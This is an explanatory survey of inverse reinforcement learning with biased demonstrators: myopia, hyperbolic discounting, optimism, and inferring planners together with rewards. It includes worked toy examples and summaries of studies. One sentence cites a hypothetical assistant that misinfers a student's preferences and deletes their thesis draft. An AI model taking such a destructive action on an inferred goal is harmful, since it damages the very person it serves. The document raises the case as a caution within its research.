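# Inferring preferences from short-sighted, hyperbolic and over-optimistic demonstrators

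## How are preferences inferred from behaviour, and where does the demonstrator's error enter?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone values from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward, such as a point for winning at chess, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. This appeals to engineers because nobody knows how to write down a reward for many everyday tasks, such as scrambling an egg.

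Economists also estimate preferences from sequences of choices, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields began independently and reached much the same equations. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade time against hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

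Both fields usually assume that people choose what best satisfies their preferences, apart from some noise. But people also make systematic errors. They look too few steps ahead (myopia), prefer a larger, later reward until a smaller one is close (hyperbolic discounting), and act as if good outcomes were more likely than they are (optimism bias). An observer who ignores these errors will attribute their effects to the person's preferences.

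### From reward to behaviour

A walker starts on square 2 of a row of five squares, with a kiosk on square 1 and a café on square 5. Each move takes the walker one square left or right, and the walk ends at either the kiosk or the café. The walker assigns a value of 5 to reaching the kiosk and 10 to reaching the café, and cares about nothing else.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of choice over time. An MDP has states (here the squares), actions (left and right), and a probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Every move in the row succeeds, so for now they are all 0 or 1. An MDP also has a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number for how much the walker values taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, here 0.9. A reward is multiplied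 by γ for each step of delay.

The kiosk is one move away and the café three. The café's 10 therefore arrives two steps later than the kiosk's 5, and from square 2 it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The walker should go right. In a larger grid nobody could compare every route like this, and the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, replaces the list of routes with a rule about single steps:

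V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) }

The sum runs over the possible next states. A state's value is the immediate reward from the best action there plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. On square 4 the café is one move away, so V = 10. On square 3, V = 0.9 × 10 = 9. On square 2, V is the larger of 5 (left) and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 (right). The quantity in braces, calculated for a single action, is that action's Q-value, which is the action's value if every later choice is the best one. So Q(2, left) = 5 and Q(2, right) = 8.1.

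Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, treat all behaviour as the result of a planner acting on a reward function. A planner is a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The demonstrator is the person or simulated agent whose behaviour is observed, and the observer is the human or algorithm that draws conclusions from it. A perfect planner solves the Bellman equation exactly, but a demonstrator's planner may be faulty, and the observer sees only its output.

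### Running the planner backwards

To get from behaviour to reward, the observer inverts the planner with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, which records how plausible each reward function looked before any observation. The middle term, the likelihood, comes from the planner, and any false assumption about the planner enters the inference there. If the observer assumes a planner that never errs, a single slip has probability zero under the true reward function and rules it out for good. Most observers therefore assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, one who takes better actions more often without always taking the best:

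P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of the best action approaches 1. The walker's choice on square 2 depends only on β and the gap between the two Q-values, 8.1 − 5 = 3.1. The probability of going right is 1/(1 + exp(−3.1β)), which is 58% when β = 0.1 and 96% when β = 1.

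Developers also use this two-option formula to train language models on human judgements. They show people pairs of answers and fit a reward model to the preferences, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives in the same form. The formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted preferences.

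Suppose the observer knows that the kiosk is worth 5 and thinks the café is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. The observer assumes β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the café is worth 10, the walker goes right with probability 0.957. If it is worth 2, going right is worth only 4.05, because the best next move would be to turn back to the kiosk, and the walker goes right with probability 0.279. Seeing the walker go right once therefore raises the observer's probability that the café is worth 10 from 50% to 77%, while seeing the walker go left instead lowers it to under 6%.

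Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and found a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. This set includes a reward of zero everywhere, since it makes all behaviour equally good. To choose from the set, they used a rule of thumb and picked the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin.

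In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) inferred a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer, and used the exponential formula above to allow for the demonstrator's mistakes. They tested the method on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states with two imperfect demonstrators. One had not finished learning its task, and the other looked ahead a fixed number of steps, slightly fewer than the task required. The Bayesian estimates came substantially closer to the true rewards than those of the earlier algorithm. The observer's model had no term for the second demonstrator's mild short-sightedness, so the result suggests that treating a small amount of myopia as noise may do little harm to the estimates.

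A year later, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. The action-by-action model can favour one route over others that are equally good. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A driver who chooses at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Making each path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward gives each route a third. The team fitted the path model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Its most likely route matched the driver's real one for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The gains over the other models were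 statistically significant, though the choice between the two forms of noise changed the result by only 1.5 percentage points.

Both versions assume the demonstrator is trying to do the best thing and sometimes fails, and this assumption has lasted. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the most common models in the field as perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a model related to the taxi model, and point out that people are more complicated than any of them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, still describe near-optimality as the standard assumption and a big limitation.

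### Random error and systematic error

*Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on modelling investors, divides human error into random slips and consistent departures from the best action, a distinction that matters to an observer inferring preferences. Boltzmann rationality models the random slips. Once the reward is fixed, it treats what a person does in a state today as independent of what they did there yesterday.

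Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use the example of someone walking to work to show how badly Boltzmann rationality can fit human behaviour. Route B is best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. An observer who knows the reward and assumes Boltzmann rationality still confidently predicts route B for day five, although most people would probably predict A. The problem is worse in reward inference, where the observer doesn't know the reward and can explain the four walks by concluding that the person likes something about route A.

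*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the plainest example, a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. An observer who treats the smoking as a choice plus random noise will conclude that the person values smoking more than quitting. The observer will also correctly predict that the person will smoke tomorrow, so checking predictions against new behaviour will not expose the mistake about what the person wants.

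More data separates the two kinds of error. Suppose the observer in the earlier example is judging whether the café is worth 10 or 2, and the truth is 10. If the walker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, about four walks in a hundred go left by accident. Each of these divides the odds in favour of the truth by nearly 17, but each of the roughly 96 walks to the right multiplies them by 3.4, so the odds still end up strongly favouring 10.

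Now suppose the walker is short-sighted and goes left every morning. After the first morning, the true reward function has a probability of 6%, and after the third, about 1 in 4,700. No later morning will raise it, because the calculation treats each choice as independent evidence when the same short-sightedness produced them all.

In a 2017 post on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans give an example involving procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last. One observer assumes that she chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days of delay, this observer is nearly certain that the task is worth less to Alice than the effort of doing it. When she then does it, the observer can only explain her behaviour by concluding that her choices were very noisy all along. The estimate of the task's worth to her jumps back to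 roughly where it began, so the observer has learned almost nothing in nine days about how much she cares. A second observer, who allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

Allowing for a systematic error helps only if it is roughly the right one. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student wanted to finish on time but underestimated the work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. An observer who assumes only noise has no grounds for preferring this explanation to the opposite one, in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting may do worse and infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues give the extreme example of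 an assistant with that belief, which might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Where each error sits in the Bellman equation

If the kind of error matters this much, the observer needs a way to describe each kind formally. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) does this by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time and having a simulated demonstrator plan with the altered version. Replacing the max with a softer choice gives Boltzmann noise. Myopia and hyperbolic discounting change the weight on future rewards, which γ normally sets. Optimism changes the transition probabilities T, raising the probability of outcomes the demonstrator would like. The reward function stays the same in all these cases, so the observer's answer can be checked against the simulated demonstrator's true preference. This is much harder with real people,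 because nobody can observe their reward function independently.

If the walker in the row of squares has a γ of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the café is still worth 10 on arrival but only 2.5 from square 2, so the walker turns left to the kiosk. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 and no noise will conclude that the café is worth less than about 6.2, because otherwise the walker would have gone there.

Whether a γ of 0.5 is an error depends on a standard outside the behaviour. In the simulations, the environment fixes the correct γ. For a person, the standard has to be something like what they would endorse on reflection, so someone who is content to be impatient isn't making a mistake.

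Hyperbolic discounting also changes the weight given to future rewards, but the relative weight of two rewards shifts as they get closer. A walker who has to pass a kiosk on the way to a café could set out for the café but stop at the kiosk. No constant γ would produce this behaviour in a walker who plans without noise.

To show the effect of optimism, we add chance to the row. Suppose the café is open on only four days in ten, and a walker who finds it shut goes hungry. From square 2, the trip to the café is worth 0.81 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.24 on average, so the kiosk is the better choice. An optimist who acts as if the café were open nine days in ten values the trip at 7.29 and heads for the café. An observer who assumes the walker's beliefs are accurate will conclude that the café is worth more than 15.4, though its true value is still 10. Short-sightedness lowers the observer's estimate and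 optimism raises it, so no single correction to the inferred rewards could work for both.

Evans and colleagues infer the planner along with the reward, so the observer does not have to choose a planner in advance. Each hypothesis combines a reward function with the demonstrator's beliefs, strength of discounting, amount of noise and way of planning. Bayes' rule has the same form as before, but the behaviour is now evidence about the whole combination, and very different combinations can fit it. A walker who values the café at 10 and has a γ of 0.5 goes left from square 2 and right from squares 3 and 4, and so does a walker who values it at 6 and has a γ of 0.9. If neither ever slips, an observer could not tell them apart even by watching every square in the row indefinitely.

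## What does a short-sighted demonstrator do, and what does an observer conclude?

An observer cannot tell an impatient walker who values the café at 10 from a patient one who values it at 6 without knowing something about how far ahead the walker looks. Researchers model short-sightedness, or myopia, in two ways, and the choice strongly affects what the observer can learn.

### Two kinds of myopia

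In the simpler version of short-sightedness, the demonstrator solves the whole Bellman equation but with a discount factor γ smaller than the correct one. Even a very distant reward keeps some weight, but as γ approaches 0, only the immediate reward matters.

The other version leaves γ alone and cuts off the horizon. The demonstrator starts by valuing every state at 0 and then updates the values h times:

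Vₙ(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × Vₙ₋₁(s′) }, starting from V₀(s) = 0 and stopping at n = h

The first update counts the immediate reward, and each further update adds the reward one step later, so after h updates the demonstrator has counted only the next h rewards. Chan and colleagues, who simulate both versions, describe this demonstrator as caring equally about all rewards within the horizon and not at all about later ones. This description is exact when γ is 1 and nearly exact when γ is 0.99.

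*Agent Design Space*, a textbook section on kinds of planner, describes a doctor who plans in two stages, a test and then a treatment. A doctor who looked only one stage ahead would never order a test that cost anything, because the benefit of a test comes through the treatment that follows. An observer who assumed the doctor had full foresight would conclude that the doctor doesn't think the test is worth its cost.

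The two versions also suit different explanations of short-sightedness. A short horizon fits a person who hasn't worked out the later consequences, while a low γ fits one who has but gives them little weight. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Owain Evans and three co-authors, distinguishes cognitive biases, which are peculiar to humans, from cognitive bounds, which affect anyone with limited time and memory. Such bounds soon limit how far ahead a person can plan. With two actions available at each step, looking 5 steps ahead means comparing 32 sequences of actions, and looking 10 steps ahead means comparing 1,024.

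Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that no value of γ can reproduce a cut-off. Exponential discounting weights a reward at delay k in proportion to γᵏ, which is positive at every delay, whereas a cut-off gives zero weight to every reward from delay h onwards.

### One choice, three demonstrators

Suppose a demonstrator must choose between a reward of 1 that is 2 steps away and a reward of 3 that is 10 steps away. The table shows how three demonstrators choose and what an observer who knows each demonstrator's planner can conclude.

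| Planner | Value of near reward | Value of far reward | Choice | Conclusion about the far reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.71 | far | more than 1.08 times the near one |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 | near | less than 5.96 times the near one |
| γ = 0.99, horizon of 5 steps | 0.98 | 0 | near | none |

The limits in the last column come from the eight extra steps needed to reach the far reward. The two rewards are equally attractive when the far one is 1/γ⁸ times the near one, which is 1.08 times for a γ of 0.99 and 5.96 times for a γ of 0.8.

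Suppose an observer assumes that everyone has a γ of 0.99 and never makes mistakes. When the demonstrator with a γ of 0.8 picks the near reward, this observer concludes that the far reward is at most 1.08 times as large, when it is really 3 times as large. An observer who knows the true γ concludes only that the far reward is less than 5.96 times as large, which is much less precise but correct.

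The two limits differ by a factor of 5.5, and this factor grows with the delay. If the far reward came 20 steps after the near one instead of 8, the factor would be about 71. Smaller errors in γ also matter, since a true value of 0.97 would move the limit from 1.08 to 1.28.

A cut-off horizon can mislead the observer more, because the error has no upper limit. The demonstrator with a horizon of 5 steps would pick the near reward whether the far one were worth 3, 300 or 3 million, and the observer who assumes full foresight would infer in every case that the far reward is worth at most 1.08.

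Evans and Goodman reported errors of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a 2015 workshop paper. In simple everyday scenarios, they simulated greedy planners, myopic planners and planners who judge their options from random simulations of what might happen. According to *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, Kumar's 2016 summary of the wider project, an observer who assumed the planners were optimal drew mistaken conclusions, and the mistakes could become arbitrarily bad.

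An observer who can vary the choice can tell the two kinds of myopia apart by raising the far reward. The demonstrator with a γ of 0.8 will switch to it once it passes 5.96, but the one with a horizon of 5 steps never will. The observer can also watch for changes of mind. Suppose a reward of 1 lies 6 steps away and a reward of 3 lies 8 steps away, and the paths to them split only at the last moment. A demonstrator with a γ of 0.8 prefers the 3 from the start. One who replans at every step with a horizon of 5 considers neither reward at first, wants the 1 two steps later, and wants the 3 two steps after that.

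An observer who knows the demonstrator's horizon can learn more about their preferences when that horizon is short. In a simulated driving task by Chan and colleagues, only the short-sighted driver's manoeuvres depended on how much the driver valued speed.

### Estimating the horizon

Usually the observer doesn't know the horizon and has to estimate it together with the reward function. Evans and Goodman showed that a single concise model could represent all their simulated planners and be used to infer preferences from any of them. But to separate impatience from weak preferences, the observer still needs another source of information, such as the behavior of several people who want the same thing.

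In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study demonstrators who share one reward function but each have their own unknown γ. One of their examples is an intensive care unit, where some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. They interpret earlier removal as a lower γ, because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's condition.

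Suppose one person picks the near reward in the earlier example and a second person picks the far one. If they share a reward function, the second person must be more patient, but their choices don't determine how patient either of them is. The same choices would result from a far reward of 3 with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.99, or from a far reward of 1.5 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99.

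Yao and colleagues found the same limit with an algorithm that assumes optimal demonstrators. It recovered the order of the discount factors but not their values. They also had to prevent it from assigning two demonstrators the same γ, because a shared γ could not account for the differences in their behaviour.

Demonstrators who choose with some noise reveal more, because the frequency of each action shows how much the actions differ in value. For any proposed set of discount factors, the observer can write one equation per demonstrator, state and action. The unknowns are the shared reward in each state and each demonstrator's value for that state. With 10 states and 4 actions, every new demonstrator adds 40 equations but only 10 unknowns, so the equations soon have no solution if the proposed discount factors are wrong.

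In a toy problem, two demonstrators weren't enough to identify the discount factors. Every pair of discount factors the researchers tried was consistent with some reward function, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors were consistent with any reward function. The same was true in two other problems, one of which offered a small reward close by and a large one far away.

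This result is encouraging, but the test gave the observer the demonstrators' exact policies. An observer with a limited record has to accept an approximate match, so some of the wrong answers become possible again. Assuming that the demonstrators share a reward function is also a strong assumption. If one doctor removes ventilators early because of different priorities rather than impatience, an algorithm that assumes shared priorities will have to attribute the difference to a low γ.

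*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) takes a simpler approach and fixes one horizon for all travellers. Its algorithm assumes that a driver weighs up all possible routes, with some noise, over the next H road segments, then follows the single best route to the destination. The main purpose was to save computation, since the noisy comparison takes much more of it than the standard shortest-path algorithm that can handle the rest of the route. An unlimited H gives a version of the path model that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers, and an H of 1 gives the action-by-action model of Ramachandran and Amir.

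Setting H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than for the path model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, considering all the nearby options and approximating the rest. The evidence for that is thin, because in tests in nine metropolitan areas their best driving model reproduced the whole route on 50.3% of trips, compared with 50.1% for the best version of the path model.

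An H of 10 also doesn't mean that drivers ignore everything more than ten segments away. If they did, a driver more than ten segments from home would have no reason to head towards it. Barnes and colleagues contrast their method with a 2015 algorithm by MacGlashan and Littman, which does assume zero reward beyond the horizon.

### A planning depth that changes with the situation

A single planning horizon may be too simple even for one person. Kim and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people planned less deeply under time pressure and stopped thinking through a plan when they foresaw a large loss. Their method, SC-AIRL, keeps one reward function for each participant but lets planning depth vary from moment to moment.

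The method extends adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains two programs against each other. A policy acts in the task, and a discriminator, which contains the reward function, learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the participant's. The policy learns to earn that reward, which makes its behaviour more like the participant's. The discriminator then adjusts the reward to reflect the remaining differences.

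SC-AIRL replaces the single policy with several, one for each planning depth in a short list, and trains them all on the same reward function. The policy with depth h adds up its rewards over h steps and uses a learned estimate, called a critic, for the value of everything after that. During this stage, the discriminator compares the participant with an equal mixture of the policies.

The researchers then freeze the reward function and the policies and fit a router, a small network that gives each depth a probability in each state. The model's prediction is a weighted average:

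P(a | s) = Σ over h of p(h | s) × πₕ(a | s)

Here πₕ is the policy with depth h and p(h | s) is the router's weight on it. The researchers adjust these weights to make the participant's recorded actions as probable as possible.

"Depth" has an unusual meaning in this model because the critic estimates the rewards beyond h steps. Kim and colleagues note that with a perfect critic, the learning signal would on average be the same at every depth. The policies differ because the critics are imperfect, so depth measures how much a policy depends on experienced rewards and how much on the critic's estimate. They therefore call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight.

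The model was fitted to people playing two computer games. In one, 52 participants had 30 seconds to guide a figure across roads with moving traffic, and the candidate planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 participants overtook cars on a three-lane highway and scored points at a rate that grew with the square of their speed. The candidate depths for this game ranged from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Eight of the 40 street maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios were set aside for testing.

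The table gives the share of test moments at which each model's most probable action was the one the participant took.

| Model | Pedestrian task | Highway task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed for each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behaviour cloning, with no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

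On the pedestrian task, using a single depth of 5 steps achieves more than half of SC-AIRL's improvement over standard AIRL. On the highway task, nearly half of the improvement comes from letting the mixture change within an episode, so the highway result is better evidence that varying the depth helps.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the inferred depths were related to personality. On the pedestrian task, participants who reported more anxiety had inferred depths that varied less from state to state (rank correlation −0.295, p = 0.033). The correlation weakened to −0.225 (p = 0.108) after the researchers controlled for game scores. The correlation could also come entirely from differences in the participants' overall mix of depths, rather than in how they responded to particular situations.

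With game scores controlled, the correlation between impulsivity and the change in inferred depth near a vehicle was −0.245 on the pedestrian task (p = 0.080) and +0.423 on the highway task (p = 0.003). The signs differ because, near a vehicle, the router put more weight on shallow policies for pedestrians and on deep ones for drivers. In both games, the more impulsive participants changed in the usual direction, but by a larger amount. Only the highway result is clear, and it is hard to rely on because the measure agreed poorly between training runs of the same model, with reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.28.

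### Does better prediction mean a more accurate reward?

SC-AIRL predicts people's actions better than standard AIRL, but the results don't show that it infers their preferences better. Behaviour cloning, which copies the participants' actions without learning anything about their preferences, had the highest accuracy on both tasks. On the highway task, 79.4% of the test actions were "do nothing", so a rule that always predicted "do nothing" would match behaviour cloning and beat every model with a reward function.

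The reward functions also changed much less than the predictions did. SC-AIRL's rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 with standard AIRL's on the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards from two training runs of SC-AIRL correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the method altered the rewards only slightly more than repeating the training did.

Part of the improvement can't have come from the reward function, because the researchers froze it before they fitted the router. In one highway run, standard AIRL had an accuracy of 0.624. An equal mixture of SC-AIRL's policies reached 0.688, and adding the router raised this to 0.720. The router therefore accounted for a third of the total gain.

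Some evidence suggests that the reward function captures more than the participants' habits. Kim and colleagues divided the pedestrian task into ten kinds of situation, according to the participant's position on the road and how close the cars were. The learned reward was higher for stepping forward than for standing still in all ten, although participants stood still more often than they stepped forward in six of them. One would expect this pattern from people who want to cross and are waiting for a gap. But the researchers also gave the policies fixed rewards for how an episode ended, including a penalty for collisions, so the learned function was only part of the policies' reward. They treat the learned function as a description of the participant within one environment, not as the participant's true reward.

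An example from Google Maps shows how a reward function can predict well for the wrong reason. The map data wrongly marked a stretch of road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and Barnes and colleagues' model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch that cancelled out the penalty for private roads. The model then recommended the right route, even though drivers weren't choosing it because they liked passing a gate.

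Chan and colleagues argue that checking by asking people what they want runs into the same problem. The errors that distort people's behaviour may also distort their reports, and a researcher with the wrong theory of those errors would misread both.

A better test is to change the environment. In the two-reward example, one observer might assume a γ of 0.99 and value both rewards at 1, while another assumes a γ of 0.8 and values the far reward at 3. Both predict that the demonstrator will choose the near reward, and they will agree as long as the distances stay the same. If the far reward moves from 10 steps away to 4, the first observer still predicts the near reward (0.98 against 0.96), but the second now predicts the far one (1.23 against 0.64). Yao and colleagues' test on new tasks used the same idea, and it revealed faults in reward functions that had fitted the original behaviour perfectly.

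Kim and colleagues tested the model on held-out maps and scenarios, but these came from the same two games with the same rules, so they are a weaker test of this kind. As a stronger test, they propose changing a participant's foresight directly, for example through time pressure. If SC-AIRL separates planning from preferences, the inferred planning depth should fall when people have to hurry, and the reward function should stay the same.

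## What does a demonstrator with hyperbolic discounting do, and can an observer see through it?

A demonstrator with a low but constant discount factor is equally impatient at every delay. If they prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, they also prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31, because each extra day of waiting shrinks a reward by the same proportion. A hyperbolic discounter would also take the $100 today but, when asked about next month, would choose to wait the extra day for $110. When the month is up, they change their mind and take the $100. An observer who sees only that final choice cannot tell that they had planned to wait.

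### How a preference reverses

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay t a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. If k is 1 and t is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 today, so the person takes $100 today instead. When the $100 is 30 days away, it is worth 100/31 = $3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = $3.44, so the person prefers the $110. Both are worth $10 when the $100 is nine days away, and after that the person prefers the $100.

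A k of 1 per day is far too steep for a real person, who wouldn't sell $100 due next month for $3.23. But the reversal happens with any k above 0.1, and it comes 10 − 1/k days before the $100 is due. With a k of 0.2, that is five days before. The reversal happens because an extra day's wait reduces a reward's value by a larger percentage when the reward is closer. With a k of 1, it halves the value of a reward that was available immediately, but takes only 3% off one that was 30 days away.

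Economists often use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) calls it the dominant model of self-control failures in behavioural economics. Its weights are 1, bγ, bγ², bγ³ and so on. The present-bias factor b shrinks every reward that isn't immediate, and γ works as it does in exponential discounting. With a b of 0.8 and a γ of 0.99, $110 tomorrow is worth about $87, so the person takes $100 now. If both rewards are delayed by a month, b shrinks them equally and the extra day lowers the value of the $110 by only 1%, so the person prefers the $110.

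The hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1 changes its mind nine days before the $100 is available, while the quasi-hyperbolic one does so only when it can take the money. An observer who could ask about the choice every day could therefore tell them apart.

Any discounting that isn't exponential can cause a reversal. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) explains why with an example of dividing spending between 1957 and 1958. Someone who makes the plan in 1956 will still agree with it in 1957 only if the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 hasn't changed. The two years are one and two steps away in 1956, but zero and one step away in 1957. For the ratio of their weights to stay the same, the second step of delay must shrink a reward by the same proportion as the first. The same argument applies to every later step, so only exponential discounting keeps the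 plan consistent. A cut-off horizon doesn't shrink rewards by the same proportion at every step either, which is why the demonstrator who looked five steps ahead kept switching between the two rewards.

Strotz makes an exception for preferences that depend on the calendar date. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because the date is near or because it is his birthday, and only the first reason changes as time passes. Someone who saves for months and then spends heavily on their birthday may be following their original plan, so a sudden change in behaviour doesn't prove that they changed their mind.

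### Three ways to plan with changing preferences

A hyperbolic discounter's best plan can change as time passes, whereas an exponential discounter's best plan today is still the best plan tomorrow. The discount function alone doesn't determine how a hyperbolic discounter handles these changes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines three ways of planning and illustrates them with an example about a gym.

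A person can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). After buying, they can exercise (−16) or go home (0). If they exercise, they get the benefits (30) one step later. They discount hyperbolically with k = 1.

At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, which is better than going home. At the gym door, the membership is already paid for and the exercise is immediate, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

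A naive person picks the plan that looks best at the moment and takes its first step, without foreseeing that they will later abandon it. They buy the membership and then go home, which leaves them worse off than if they had stayed home. A sophisticated person predicts what they will do at each later point and chooses the best action given that prediction. They foresee that they would turn back at the gym door, so they don't buy the membership. A resolute person keeps to the plan that was best at the start, so they buy the membership and exercise.

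Skalse and Abate prove that these three kinds of planning are identical when discounting is exponential. They also show that a resolute person's action can depend on both the state and when they arrive in it. A resolute person who starts the day at the gym door, already a member, would go home, but one who has just bought the membership as part of a plan would exercise. An observer who assumes that actions depend only on the current state can't describe this behaviour.

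Strotz had described similar people in 1955. He called the person who doesn't notice the inconsistency a spendthrift, and thought that a rational person who noticed it would either plan around their future disobedience or prevent it. His paper opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up. In the gym example, a contract with a fine of 2 for skipping the session would similarly prevent the change of mind. At the door, exercising (−1) would be better than paying the fine (−2). Exercising is worth +1 when judged in advance, so a sophisticated person would sign. A consistent planner who knows what lies ahead has no reason to accept a fine on their later choices, so signing such a contract is good evidence that a person expects to change their mind.

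Strotz saw nothing obviously irrational in preferences that shift like this. He thought the mistake was to plan as if they wouldn't. The person wants different things at the start and at the gym door, so an observer who wants to help needs some reason for favoring one preference over the other.

### What the observer concludes at the gym

Suppose an observer knows the costs of the membership and the exercise, and wants to infer the benefit, which is actually 30. The table compares an observer who knows exactly how the person plans with one who assumes exponential discounting with a γ of 0.9. Neither observer allows for noise.

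| Planner | Behaviour | Benefit inferred with the true planner | Benefit inferred with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | buys, exercises | more than 27 | more than 19 |
| Naive | buys, goes home | between 27 and 32 | no value fits |
| Sophisticated | goes home at once | less than 32 | less than 19 |

Buying looks worthwhile at the start if the benefit is more than 27, and exercising looks worthwhile at the door if it is more than 32. The naive person buys but doesn't exercise, which places the benefit between 27 and 32, so the observer learns more from this broken plan than from either of the other two behaviours. This holds only when the observer already knows the planner and the other rewards, and Skalse and Abate prove that some ambiguity about the full reward function remains even then.

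The observer who assumes a γ of 0.9 sees that the sophisticated person didn't join and wrongly concludes that this person values fitness at less than 19.

The naive person buys a membership and then goes home. A consistent planner wouldn't do both, whatever the benefit of exercise. This observer can explain the behaviour by supposing that the person likes buying memberships, so that buying has a reward of at least 0 instead of −1. Otherwise, the observer has to treat at least one of the two choices as a slip.

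Noise can reasonably explain one wasted membership, but not a habit of wasting them. A consistent planner who thinks the exercise is worth the effort will sometimes skip it because of noise, but less than half the time. One who doesn't think so is sure to lose by buying a membership, and will buy one less than half the time. So noise can't explain someone who usually buys a membership and then usually skips the exercise. After seeing enough wasted memberships, an observer who assumes consistent discounting can only conclude that the person enjoys buying them.

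### Inferring the discounting together with the preferences

Evans and colleagues avoid this mistake by letting the observer consider inconsistent planners as well. Their model keeps track of a delay d, which is the number of steps ahead the demonstrator is imagining:

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here EU is the expected utility of an action, and a′ is the action the demonstrator expects to take in the next state. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, with EU in place of the Q-value. d is 0 for a real choice, as opposed to an imagined one.

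Naive and sophisticated demonstrators differ only in how they predict a′. A naive demonstrator assumes their later self will choose with a delay of d + 1, as if still discounting from today. A sophisticated one resets the delay to 0, because the later self will discount from the moment of choice. In the gym example, a naive person at the start evaluates the choice at the door with a delay of 1. Exercising is then worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2, so they expect to exercise. A sophisticated person uses a delay of 0, finds that exercising is worth −1, and expects to go home.

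An unused gym membership is some evidence that its buyer is naive. Suppose the observer knows the gym rewards and that k and β are both 1. A naive person then buys a membership and goes home 50% of the time, compared with 28% for a sophisticated person, who sometimes buys by accident or in the hope of exercising. If the observer initially thought both types equally likely, one unused membership would raise the probability of naivety to 64%, and three to 85%.

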